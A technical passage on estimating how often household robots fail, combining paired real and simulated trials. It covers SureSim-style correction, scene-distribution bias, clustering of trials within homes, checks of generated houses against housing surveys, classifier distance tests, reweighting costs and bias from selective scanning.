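The weight prevents a loss, but with only two shared failures the gain over real trials alone is tiny.

Very rare failures are harder still. If a robot fails in 1 real home in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that it succeeds in all 50 real trials. If it also succeeds in all the simulated copies, every difference between the real and simulated results is zero, and so is the rectifier's estimated standard error. The simulated rate then seems to need no correction. But at 95% confidence, 50 agreements are compatible with disagreement in up to about 6% of homes, which is sixty times the robot's failure rate.

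### Sixty paired trials on a table

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm at one table, so their "environments" were objects and starting positions, not homes. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph with a commercial tool. For the additional simulations, they used up to about 2,100 objects from RoboCasa, a simulation library.

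One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, from 200 demonstrations, and was tested on other objects. The other was π0, which the team had trained further to put seven kinds of object in a box. A trial could earn partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp, and earned 1 for completing the task. To make the real and simulated trials in each pair match better, the team used the same random seed for both and averaged 20 simulated runs that started close to the real starting position.

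These are the results with 60 paired trials:

| Test | Average real score | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of paired differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

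For the tomato policy, 700 additional simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The usual large-sample formula, applied to the variances in the table, suggests a saving of over 40% of the trials. The actual saving was smaller, probably partly because SureSim uses more cautious intervals, which are valid for any sample size.

Extra simulations soon stop helping. For π0 with four positions, the main version of SureSim gained almost nothing from simulations beyond about the first 500, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials.

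The last test is the most relevant to a good household robot. Without the hardest starting position, π0 nearly always succeeded, and the simulator couldn't predict the few exceptions. The paired differences varied twice as much as the real scores, so the simulations were no help. As robots improve, engineers will often be in this situation unless their simulators can predict individual failures.

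Badithela and colleagues also checked whether their intervals contain the true average as often as they should. Since nobody knows the true average for a physical robot, they used artificial data and a second simulation with different lighting in place of reality. SureSim's intervals passed this check. A rival method sometimes gave narrower intervals, but in some tests they missed the true average too often as the number of simulations grew.

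### The error that pairing leaves behind

All these guarantees require the large simulated set and the paired homes to come from the same distribution. If the large set comes from a house generator, it has the distribution g, while the paired homes come from the distribution of real homes, r. The expected result is then

Σ g F_sim + Σ r F_real − Σ r F_sim = μ + (Σ g F_sim − Σ r F_sim)

where μ is the true failure rate, Σ r F_real. The part in brackets is the difference between the simulated rates in generated and real homes. Pairing removes the simulation error and leaves a scene-distribution error.

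In the earlier example, 10% of generated houses and 40% of real homes are cluttered, and the physical robot fails in 0.1% of tidy homes and 6% of cluttered ones. The true rate is 2.46%, and the simulated rate is 0.59% in generated houses and 2.06% in real homes. The corrected estimate is on average

0.59% + (2.46% − 2.06%) = 0.99%

which is still 1.47 points too low. More paired homes would only make the estimate converge more tightly on 0.99%.

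The 50-home example has the same weakness. Its corrected rate can also be written as 14% + (8% − 10%), so the whole adjustment from 14% to 12% comes from the gap between the simulated rates in the generated houses and in the copies of real homes. If both sets come from the same distribution, the gap is due to chance, and the estimate correctly allows for the 50 homes being harder than average. If the generator makes houses that are too easy, the correction biases an otherwise unbiased estimate of 14%. The gap is too small to show which is true, because the simulated rate in the 50 copies has a standard error of 4.2 points. A smaller λ reduces any such bias in proportion, but only by making less use of the simulations.

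Badithela and colleagues state their assumption that the paired and additional objects come from one distribution. To support it, they removed RoboCasa objects, such as plates, that had no counterpart among the real ones, and they show that the two sets of simulated scores have broadly similar distributions. But for π0 with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the additional ones, so the correction lowers the real average from 0.825 to about 0.78. Chance may explain part of the gap, since there were only about 120 real objects, but the additional objects may also be harder to handle. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a similar estimator for robot arms and makes the same assumption, drawing all its environments from one distribution.

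### Removing both errors

The cleanest solution is to use scans of real homes instead of generated houses. Engineers could choose 1,050 homes at random from the population, scan them all, and take the robot to a random 50 of them. Both sets would then come from r, and the expected result would be μ. The result would be only slightly less precise, because the paired homes contribute most of the uncertainty. If the robot also fails in the real trials in all five homes where it fails in simulation, the standard error is 2.9 points with 1,000 additional scanned homes, compared with 2.8 with 10,000 generated houses. Even 200 additional scans would give 3.5 points, compared with 4.9 from the real trials alone.

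The paired and unpaired scans have to be of equal quality. If engineers correct the 50 paired copies by hand but leave holes in the other 1,000, the simulator will behave differently in the two sets, and the correction calculated from the first won't be valid for the second. They also have to record the clutter present during each trial, since a copy of a tidied living room is a poor match for the same room a week later.

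The alternative is to keep the generated houses and reweight them. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, derive estimators for cases where the two sets have different distributions. One targets the population of the labelled data, here the real homes, and reweights the predictions to match it. In the example, each tidy generated house gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 and each cluttered one 0.4/0.1. This raises the simulated rate to 2.06%, and adding the rectifier of 0.40 percentage points gives the correct 2.46%.

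The choice of which set to reweight determines which population the estimate describes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues also allow for different distributions, but their target is the population of the large unlabelled set, so they reweight the labelled data. With generated houses as the large set, that version would estimate how often a physical robot would fail in the generator's houses if someone built them. Here that is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 6% = 0.69%, which is not the rate a buyer wants to know.

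Reweighting also requires knowing the share of cluttered homes. The 50 paired homes give an estimate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Surveying more homes, which doesn't require a robot, would make the estimate more precise.

Zou and colleagues also require overlap, meaning that every kind of home could appear in either set, so homes that a generator never makes are still a problem. In the earlier example, falls at a step between two rooms add one percentage point to the real failure rate. If the simulated copies include the step and the simulated robot falls equally often, the paired outcomes agree on average, so the rectifier adds nothing for the step. The generated houses, which lack the step, add nothing either, so the estimate is one percentage point too low.

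A less accurate copy would fix this. If the scanning software flattened the step, the simulated robot would succeed where the physical one fell, and the rectifier would add the missing point to the failure rate.

### Homes, not episodes, are the evidence

Taking a robot to a new home is expensive, so engineers will want to run many trials in each one. But the outcomes in one home are correlated, as they probably were in Figure's test. Suppose there are m trials per home, each outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes in the same home have correlation ρ. The average for one home has the variance

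(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the total number of trials by it gives the number of independent trials that would be equally precise. Here are three ways to spend 200 trials if the failure rate is 14% and ρ is 0.3:

| Homes | Trials per home | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
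| 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 30 | 6.4 points |
| 50 | 4 | 1.9 | 105 | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 | 2.5 points |

With ten homes, even an unlimited number of trials would be equivalent to only 10/0.3, or about 33, independent trials, and the standard error would never fall below 6.0 points. So small a sample of homes is also likely to miss rare layouts. If ρ was only 0.1 in Figure's rented homes, its 420 trials were equivalent to about 183 independent ones, and the standard error was 3.7 points.

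For a corrected rate, the correlation that matters is between the differences in paired real and simulated results. If a simulated copy of a home omits the rug fringe that catches the robot's wheels, the physical robot may fail every time and the simulated one never. Twenty trials in that home would reveal only one fault in one copy. Repeating trials still helps, because averaging several runs reduces the effect of chance on each home's result and makes real and simulated results easier to compare.

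The best number of trials per home depends on the costs. If adding a home costs k times as much as one more trial, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

m = √(k(1 − ρ)/ρ)

For k = 20 and ρ = 0.3, that is about seven trials per home.

Ignoring correlation within clusters, such as between trials in the same home, can make confidence intervals far too narrow. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested this on television news, using face recognition to identify the politicians on screen. The standard PPI++ intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time but did so less than 60% of the time. Broska and Howes calculate the standard error from cluster totals instead, which can raise coverage to 95%. Their guarantee relies on a large number of clusters, however, so it would offer little protection in a test with ten homes.

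A spread of results between homes is not enough to estimate ρ. In *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the vision-language model Gemma 4 31B controlled a simulated robot and smart-home devices in ten homes based on real floor plans. It completed 4 of 17 tasks (24%) in the worst home and 8 of 15 (53%) in the best. However, it attempted each task only once per home, and the tasks vary greatly in difficulty. The spread is also no wider than chance would produce if the success rate were 42% in every home. The chi-square statistic is 5.7, while chance alone would give an average of 9. The homes could still differ, since 15 to 19 tasks per home are too few to detect moderate differences.

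The experiment does show that results from a single home can be misleading. ElMallah and colleagues ran most of their tests in one house they had designed by hand. With the same mix of tasks, Gemma's failure rate was 40% in that house and 58% in the ten others. In one task, a smoke alarm goes off because a resident is cooking, and the robot should leave the stove on. Gemma left it on in both of its runs in the main house, but switched it off in seven of the eight other homes where it had the same task.

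## How layouts and clutter could be checked against real homes

SureSim's correction gives the right failure rate only if the simulated houses have the same mix of features as real homes, or if engineers can reweight them to match. Both conditions require comparing generated houses with real ones. Single quantities, such as floor area, are the easiest to compare because they can be taken from a housing survey. Measuring clutter is harder because it means going into people's homes, and checking how clutter varies with layout is harder still.

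### Rooms, floor area and stairs

The American Housing Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for the US housing department (HUD), is the largest regular survey of the country's homes. The bureau released tables from the 2023 round in September 2024, according to its *AHS Table Creator Release Notes* (2025). It planned to start the next round in May 2025, but its *American Housing Survey to Adopt New Data Collection Model* (2025) gives a new date of January 2026 or later.

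The energy survey that supplied the figures for ceilings and stairs is more recent. EIA's *Structural and geographic characteristics of U.S. homes, by home size, 2024* (2026) breaks down 132.5 million homes by floor area. These shares come from its preliminary counts:

| Floor area (square feet) | Share of US homes | Share of these with two or more storeys or a split level |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 24% | At least 4% |
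| 1,000 to 1,499 | 22% | At least 17% |
| 1,500 to 1,999 | 17% | At least 36% |
| 2,000 to 2,499 | 13% | At least 47% |
| 2,500 to 2,999 | 8% | At least 54% |
| 3,000 or more | 15% | At least 63% |

The last column gives minimums, like the earlier figure of 31% for all homes, because EIA did not ask people in apartments and mobile homes about storeys. A generator that put stairs in 31% of its houses regardless of size would match that total, but its largest houses would have stairs only half as often as real ones. Checking floor area and stairs together would catch this error, which separate checks would miss. For combinations that the published tables don't cover, HUD provides a public file of individual households' answers to the 2023 survey.

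Sources can disagree even on a simple quantity like floor area. NAHB (2024) reports, from the American Housing Survey, that a third of existing homes have less than 1,500 square feet, while EIA's table puts the share at 47%. EIA counts basements in floor area, which should make homes look larger, so its definition can't explain why it finds more small ones. NAHB may have meant mainly single-family houses, but EIA's share for those is only 26%. A generator could match one of these figures exactly and still be at least 13 percentage points from another.

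Any check also has to compare the same quantity in generated and real homes. ProcTHOR's homes have an average navigable area of 67 square metres. The average US home has 1,845 square feet, or 171 square metres, according to EIA's *Average square footage of U.S. homes, 2024* (2026). But navigable area leaves out the floor under the furniture, so comparing these two figures exaggerates the difference.

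ProcTHOR's empty floor plans allow a better comparison. A typical plan with a bedroom, bathroom, kitchen and living room has about 130 square metres before the corner cuts and perhaps 104 after them. EIA doesn't count bathrooms as rooms, so this plan matches its three-room homes, which average 834 square feet, or 77 square metres. After the cuts, the ProcTHOR plan is still about a third larger, which gives a robot more space to turn round.

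Deitke and colleagues published no survey comparison of this kind for ProcTHOR, although its 10,000 houses are public and counting their rooms would take little work. The newer *EnvDreamer* (Swain, Han and Torralba, 2026) describes 20,000 indoor environments designed with language models, including some offices. Most have three to six rooms. In EIA's survey, 53% of homes have three to six rooms besides bathrooms, and 43% have more. Swain and colleagues control the number of rooms through written specifications, so someone who wanted a sample of American homes could include EIA's shares in them.

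### Counting what lies on the floor

EIA asked households how many windows they have, whether they own a hot tub and how many light bulbs they keep on for at least four hours a day. Its tables on home size and floor area don't cover toys on the floor or dishes on the counter.

Generators differ widely in how many objects they put in a room. Most EnvDreamer rooms contain 8 to 18 objects, and the occasional cluttered one has about 30. SceneSmith's average room has 71, more than twice as many as EnvDreamer's cluttered rooms. Part of the gap may come from what each team counts as an object. Without measurements from a population of real household scenes, there is no way to tell which generator is closer to real homes.

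Researchers would need a definition of clutter that a person in a real home and a program in a generated house can apply in the same way. For a wheeled robot, they could count the loose objects on the floor that are over one centimetre high and lie where the robot might drive. For an arm that clears tables, they could count the objects within ten centimetres of each mug. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' clutter score would not work for either purpose, because it measures surface area and includes walls.

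Measuring how common a feature is would take a manageable number of visits if the feature is common. If 40% of homes are cluttered, visiting about 370 random homes would give that share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. One visit per home is enough if the visits happen at random times, because a robot that works every day encounters a home in all its states and a random visit samples one of them.

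A single visit to each home can't show whether 40% of homes are always cluttered or every home is cluttered 40% of the time. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but the difference matters a lot to a buyer, because in the first case some families' robots fail far more often than others'.

### Training a classifier to spot generated homes

A generator could produce the right floor areas and the right total amount of clutter but put the clutter in the wrong homes. Khanna and colleagues and the SceneBloom team used co-occurrence rankings and the maximum mean discrepancy, which can detect some of these errors. A more general test is to train a classifier to tell generated homes from real ones and measure how well it does on homes it has never seen.

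Suppose the test set contains equal numbers of generated and real homes. Let A be the set of homes that the classifier labels as generated. It is right about a generated home with probability g(A) and about a real one with probability 1 − r(A), so its accuracy is

½ g(A) + ½ [1 − r(A)] = ½ + ½ [g(A) − r(A)]

The total variation distance covers every possible event, including a home's being in A, so g(A) − r(A) can't be larger than that distance. Rearranging gives

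TV(g, r) ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 90% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.8. This minimum is an estimate because the accuracy is measured on a limited number of test homes. Its 95% interval is about 0.76 to 0.84 with 1,000 test homes and 0.68 to 0.92 with 100.

In the tidy-and-cluttered example, 10% of generated houses and 40% of real homes are cluttered. If that is the only difference, the best classifier calls every cluttered home real and every tidy one generated. It correctly labels 90% of the generated houses and 40% of the real homes, for an accuracy of 65%. The formula gives 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, which equals the distance between the two distributions.

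The test can detect a difference between generated and real homes but can't rule one out. An accuracy of 50% means that this classifier found no difference, but a better one might.

Accuracy can also be misleading when the test set has unequal numbers of generated and real homes. If 80% of the homes are generated, a classifier that labels every home as generated is 80% accurate, even though it can't tell the two kinds apart. With unequal numbers, researchers should report g(A) and r(A) separately, since the distance is at least their difference, whatever the group sizes.

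### When the wallpaper gives the answer away

High classifier accuracy doesn't show that a failure rate is wrong, because the classifier may have found a difference that hardly affects the robot, such as ProcTHOR's high ceilings. If half of real homes have patterned wallpaper and no generated house does, a classifier that uses only the walls is right 75% of the time, but a robot that navigates by lidar can't detect the pattern.

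Sun, Goel and Chang (2025) tested an older generator, DiffuScene, in *SemLayoutDiff*. They drew a thousand of its bedrooms from above in several styles. For each style, they trained a classifier to distinguish these pictures from pictures of reference rooms.

| How the rooms were drawn | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Furniture with realistic textures, square floors | 50% |
| Furniture coloured by type, square floors | 54% |
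| The same, with a new set of colours | 58% |
| The new colours in different drawing software | 72% |
| The same, zoomed in | 87% |
| Not zoomed in, reference rooms with their actual floor shape | 100% |

The furniture arrangements were the same throughout, but accuracy ranged from chance to perfect. In the last row, the generated rooms could be identified by their floor shape, because DiffuScene's rooms still had square floors.

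Sun and colleagues suspected that the classifier was also recognising individual pieces of furniture, since DiffuScene's rooms reuse a small part of the available library. They trained another classifier using only a list of the 3D models in each room, and it was correct about 99% of the time. When they trained and tested it on reference rooms alone, split at random into two groups, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

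The paper doesn't report whether the test sets were balanced. If they were, the 99% result implies a distance of at least 0.98, so the general bound would allow the failure rates in the two sets of rooms to differ by 98 percentage points or more. But the classifier detects which model of bed a room contains, and another bed of the same size would make little difference to most robots.

Low classifier accuracy can be just as misleading. Suppose 1% of real homes have a step down into the living room, generated houses never do, and everything else matches. The best classifier labels a home as real if it has the step and as generated otherwise. It is right about every generated house and 1% of the real homes, an accuracy of 50.5%. If the robot falls at every such step, its real failure rate is one percentage point higher than its simulated one, even though most people would take 50.5% as proof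 of a near-perfect generator.

Engineers can fix this by giving the classifier only features that plausibly cause failures, such as the width of the narrowest gap on the robot's route, the number of small objects on the floor, the presence of steps and whether the target is visible from the start. They measure these features the same way in both sets of homes.

If generated and real homes with the same list of features, z, have the same average failure rate, then the overall failure rates can differ only because the distributions of z differ. The total variation bound then applies with the distance between the two distributions of z in place of the distance between the distributions of whole homes. The new distance is never larger than the old one and can be much smaller, because differences in details outside z, such as wallpaper, no longer count.

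Engineers can test in simulation whether a feature can safely be left out of the comparison with real homes. For example, they can repaint the walls of a thousand generated houses, rerun the policy from the same starting points, and see whether the failure rate changes. The result depends on the policy. A camera-based policy may fail more often in front of patterned wallpaper, in which case the comparison should include wallpaper.

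### Designer rooms in place of real ones

The reference rooms in the SemLayoutDiff experiment were also digital designs rather than real rooms. They came from 3D-FRONT, a collection of rooms that *SceneCritic* (Sengupta, Ao and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) describes as professionally designed. Tests of layout generators often use 3D-FRONT as the standard of realism, and *RoomTokens* (Sun and Chang, 2026) still compares its generated rooms with it.

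3D-FRONT is a poor reference for clutter. The average bedroom in the SemLayoutDiff test set contains 5.1 objects, so a generator that matched it perfectly would produce bedrooms with little besides a bed and a wardrobe. Khanna and colleagues note that the collection has no populated kitchens or bathrooms. Before using the rooms, Sun and colleagues removed those with unusual dimensions, rare types of object, overlapping or misplaced furniture, or too many or too few objects. These steps make sense for training a generator, but several of them remove rooms where a robot might fail.

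Sengupta and colleagues combine 3D-FRONT with two collections based on real places, one of 1,511 scans of indoor spaces and the other of 61,530 labelled photographs. They use this data to record how large each type of object usually is, what it rests on and what it appears with. Their program, SceneCritic, checks generated layouts against these records. But all its data on which way furniture faces come from 3D-FRONT's designed rooms, because the other two collections don't include direction.

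SceneCritic also counts unusual arrangements as violations, such as a chair that doesn't face its table. RoomTokens gives a higher score to rooms with less furniture in front of doors and windows. Both measures help find mistakes in a layout. For estimating a failure rate, though, the best score would be the one real homes get, and real homes have blocked doors and chairs facing the wrong way. If furniture partly blocks a door in 15% of real rooms, a generator that never blocks one leaves out a condition that the robot would meet in 15% of rooms.

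### The price of reweighting

Once a check has found a difference, reweighting can correct it, and a classifier can even supply the weights. Suppose the classifier learned from equal numbers of real and generated homes and outputs an accurate probability c(x) that a home is real. Then c(x) = r(x)/[r(x) + g(x)], and rearranging gives the weight:

r(x)/g(x) = c(x)/[1 − c(x)]

In the tidy-and-cluttered example, a cluttered home is real with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, so its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A tidy home is real with probability 0.4, so its weight is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Dividing the shares directly gives the same weights. If the classifier identifies every generated house with near certainty, as in the 99% experiment, c(x) is close to zero for all of them and the weights are useless.

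Even correct weights make the estimate less precise. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of unweighted houses that would give about the same precision:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

When the weights average 1, as they do here, this is the number of houses divided by the average squared weight. Moving from 10% to 40% cluttered homes gives an average squared weight of

0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × 0.67² = 1.6 + 0.4 = 2

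so 10,000 generated houses are worth about 5,000.

That loss is easy to accept, but losses from independent features multiply. Suppose the generator has ten independent features, each present in 10% of its houses and 40% of real homes. The weight of a house is then the product of ten weights, and the average squared weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This reduces the effective sample size to about 0.1% of the total, so 10,000 houses are equivalent to about 10 equally weighted ones. If only three of the features affect the robot and engineers weight by those alone, the effective sample size is 1,250.

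The effective sample size is a rule of thumb that doesn't account for where the failures occur. In the example with one feature, the robot fails in 5% of cluttered homes and 0.1% of tidy ones, so most failures occur in the houses with a weight of 4. The standard error is 0.28 percentage points with 10,000 reweighted houses, compared with 0.14 with 10,000 houses generated with the right share of clutter. The reweighted houses therefore give about the same precision as 2,500 houses generated with the right share, half the number given by the rule.

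Generating new houses with the right shares avoids the loss. This is usually the better choice with ProcTHOR, which makes 10,000 houses in an hour, if it has a setting for the feature. Reweighting makes more sense for SceneSmith, where each new room costs about $14, or when the policy has already run and the robot tests took more resources than generating the houses.

### Three hundred homes

Reweighting and changing a setting both require someone to have noticed the feature in real homes first. If 1% of homes have it, the chance that a random home doesn't is 0.99, and the chance that n random homes all lack it is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once,

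0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

which means 299 homes. As a rule, a feature with frequency p requires about 3/p homes. A test in 30 homes, the number Figure rented, would have only a 26% chance of including one with the feature, even if the homes were a random sample.

Measuring how common a feature is takes many more homes than seeing it once. A feature found in 1% of homes appears three times on average in a sample of 300. If it does appear three times, the 95% interval for its true frequency runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, a factor of 14, and the weight for houses with that feature is uncertain by the same factor. Researchers would need nearly 2,500 homes to estimate the frequency with a standard error of about 20% of its true value.

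Real homes also have many unusual features, any of which may cause a robot to fail. If 50 such features each occur independently in 1% of homes, a survey of 299 homes has only an 8% chance of including every feature at least once. Surveying about 685 homes would raise that chance to 95%.

These calculations also assume that homes are independent. Three hundred flats in ten apartment blocks may share only ten floor plans, so a survey of them could easily miss a layout found in 1% of the country's homes.

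### Whose homes get scanned

A random sample requires that every household could be chosen and that those chosen agree. Collections of scanned homes instead consist of places that someone decided to scan. Matterport's scans are widely used to advertise property, so homes for sale or rent are probably overrepresented, and sellers have a reason to tidy up before a scan. Homes are less likely to appear if their occupants can't afford a scan, don't want strangers inside or are embarrassed by the mess.

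Floor area is one measurable sign of bias. The average MP3D scan has 328 square metres of navigable floor, nearly twice the total floor area of the average US home. Khanna and colleagues point out that MP3D includes large public and commercial spaces as well as homes. The average for HM3DSem is 114 square metres, which is plausible for an average home after accounting for furniture. However, a realistic average floor area doesn't show that a collection has a realistic amount of clutter.

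Refusals and tidying can together hide a serious error. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 households for permission to scan their homes, and 400 of the homes are cluttered and 600 tidy. Thirty percent of the tidy households agree but only 10% of the cluttered ones, so the researchers scan 180 tidy homes and 40 cluttered ones. If half of the cluttered households clean up before the visit, the researchers find clutter in 20 of 220 homes, or 9%, compared with 40% of the homes they asked to scan.

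The generator in the earlier example produces cluttered houses 10% of the time, so this survey would seem to confirm that its rate is realistic. But both figures would be far below the true share of 40%, and surveying more households would only make their agreement look more convincing.

Official surveys face refusals as well. Declining response rates are one reason HUD is changing how it collects the American Housing Survey, according to the Census Bureau. But survey statisticians usually know something about the households that refuse, such as their location and type of building, and can give more weight to similar households that take part. Someone who scans homes could similarly record the number of rooms, the number of children and whether the household rents, then weight the homes to match the national survey. This would correct for scanning too few families with children, but not for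 any tendency of the families who agreed to be tidier than those who refused.

To measure the effect of tidying, researchers could ask some participants to photograph their floors at random times in the week before the scan. The difference between the photographs and the scan would show how much people had cleaned up, at least among those willing to send photographs.

### Scanned walls, generated clutter

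People don't move walls or wardrobes when they tidy up, so a scan of a tidied home can still give an accurate layout. *Phone2Proc*, the method from the Allen Institute for AI that adapts ProcTHOR to a particular home, takes the layout from a scan and generates the clutter.

The user walks through the home with an iPhone or iPad for up to about ten minutes. Apple's scanning software records the walls, doors and windows and draws a box around each large object, such as a bed, sofa or fridge, but ignores small objects. ProcTHOR then fills each box with a random piece of furniture of the right type and similar size. It also places small objects on the furniture, puts boxes, dumbbells, pillows and plants on the floor, and varies the lighting and materials. A machine with eight graphics processors can make 1,000 versions of a home in about an hour.

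The researchers took a policy trained on ProcTHOR-10K, trained it further on these versions of each test location, and ran it on a real wheeled robot about 60 centimetres tall with an ordinary colour camera. The locations were a three-room apartment, a six-room apartment, a test scene built in a laboratory, a conference room and a cafeteria. The robot had to find five objects from three starting points in each location.

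The success rate rose from 34.7% (26 of 75 attempts) for the earlier ProcTHOR policy to 70.7% (53 of 75). The whole study covered 234 attempts, including tests with moved furniture, extra clutter, changed lighting and people walking around. The improvement is far too large to be due to chance in individual attempts, but only two of the five locations were homes, and the 29% failure rate is for a robot that has practised in copies of the place where it works.

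As with SceneBloom's houses, good results from training don't show that the clutter appears with realistic frequency. One way to check is to compare the policy's failure rate in the generated versions of an apartment with its failure rate in the apartment itself over several weeks of ordinary use.

The same method could show whether a generator's error comes mainly from its layouts or from its clutter. Engineers would run a policy in ordinary generated houses, then in scanned layouts from a random sample of homes with generated clutter, and finally in the same layouts with the clutter that people actually had. The first two runs differ only in layout and the last two only in clutter. Here is an invented example:

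| Layout | Clutter | Failure rate | Share of generated houses | Share with real layouts and generated clutter | Share of real homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomy | Tidy | 1% | 72% | 45% | 35% |
| Roomy | Cluttered | 4% | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| Tight | Tidy | 3% | 18% | 45% | 25% |
| Tight | Cluttered | 20% | 2% | 5% | 25% |
| **All homes** | | | **1.98%** | **3.00%** | **6.70%** |

The generator's failure rate is 4.7 percentage points too low. Its layouts account for 1.0 point and its clutter for the other 3.7, so better floor plans alone would fix less than a quarter of the error. Part of the clutter error comes from missing the link between clutter and layout. In this example, 40% of real homes are cluttered, but the share is 30% in roomy homes and 50% in tight ones. A generator with the right layouts that cluttered 40% of both roomy and tight homes would give a failure rate of 6.0%, still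 0.7 points too low.

The middle column is much easier to measure than the last one. Scanning 300 homes for ten minutes each would take 50 hours, not counting travel, and the occupants could tidy up beforehand without spoiling the result. Measuring the last column requires recording the clutter as people live with it.

Phone2Proc's rules for doors and clutter would have to change before they could be used this way. It leaves every door between rooms at least 80% open, so the robot never finds one closed. The objects it scatters on the floor are mostly large enough for the robot to see and steer around, unlike a charging cable or a sock.
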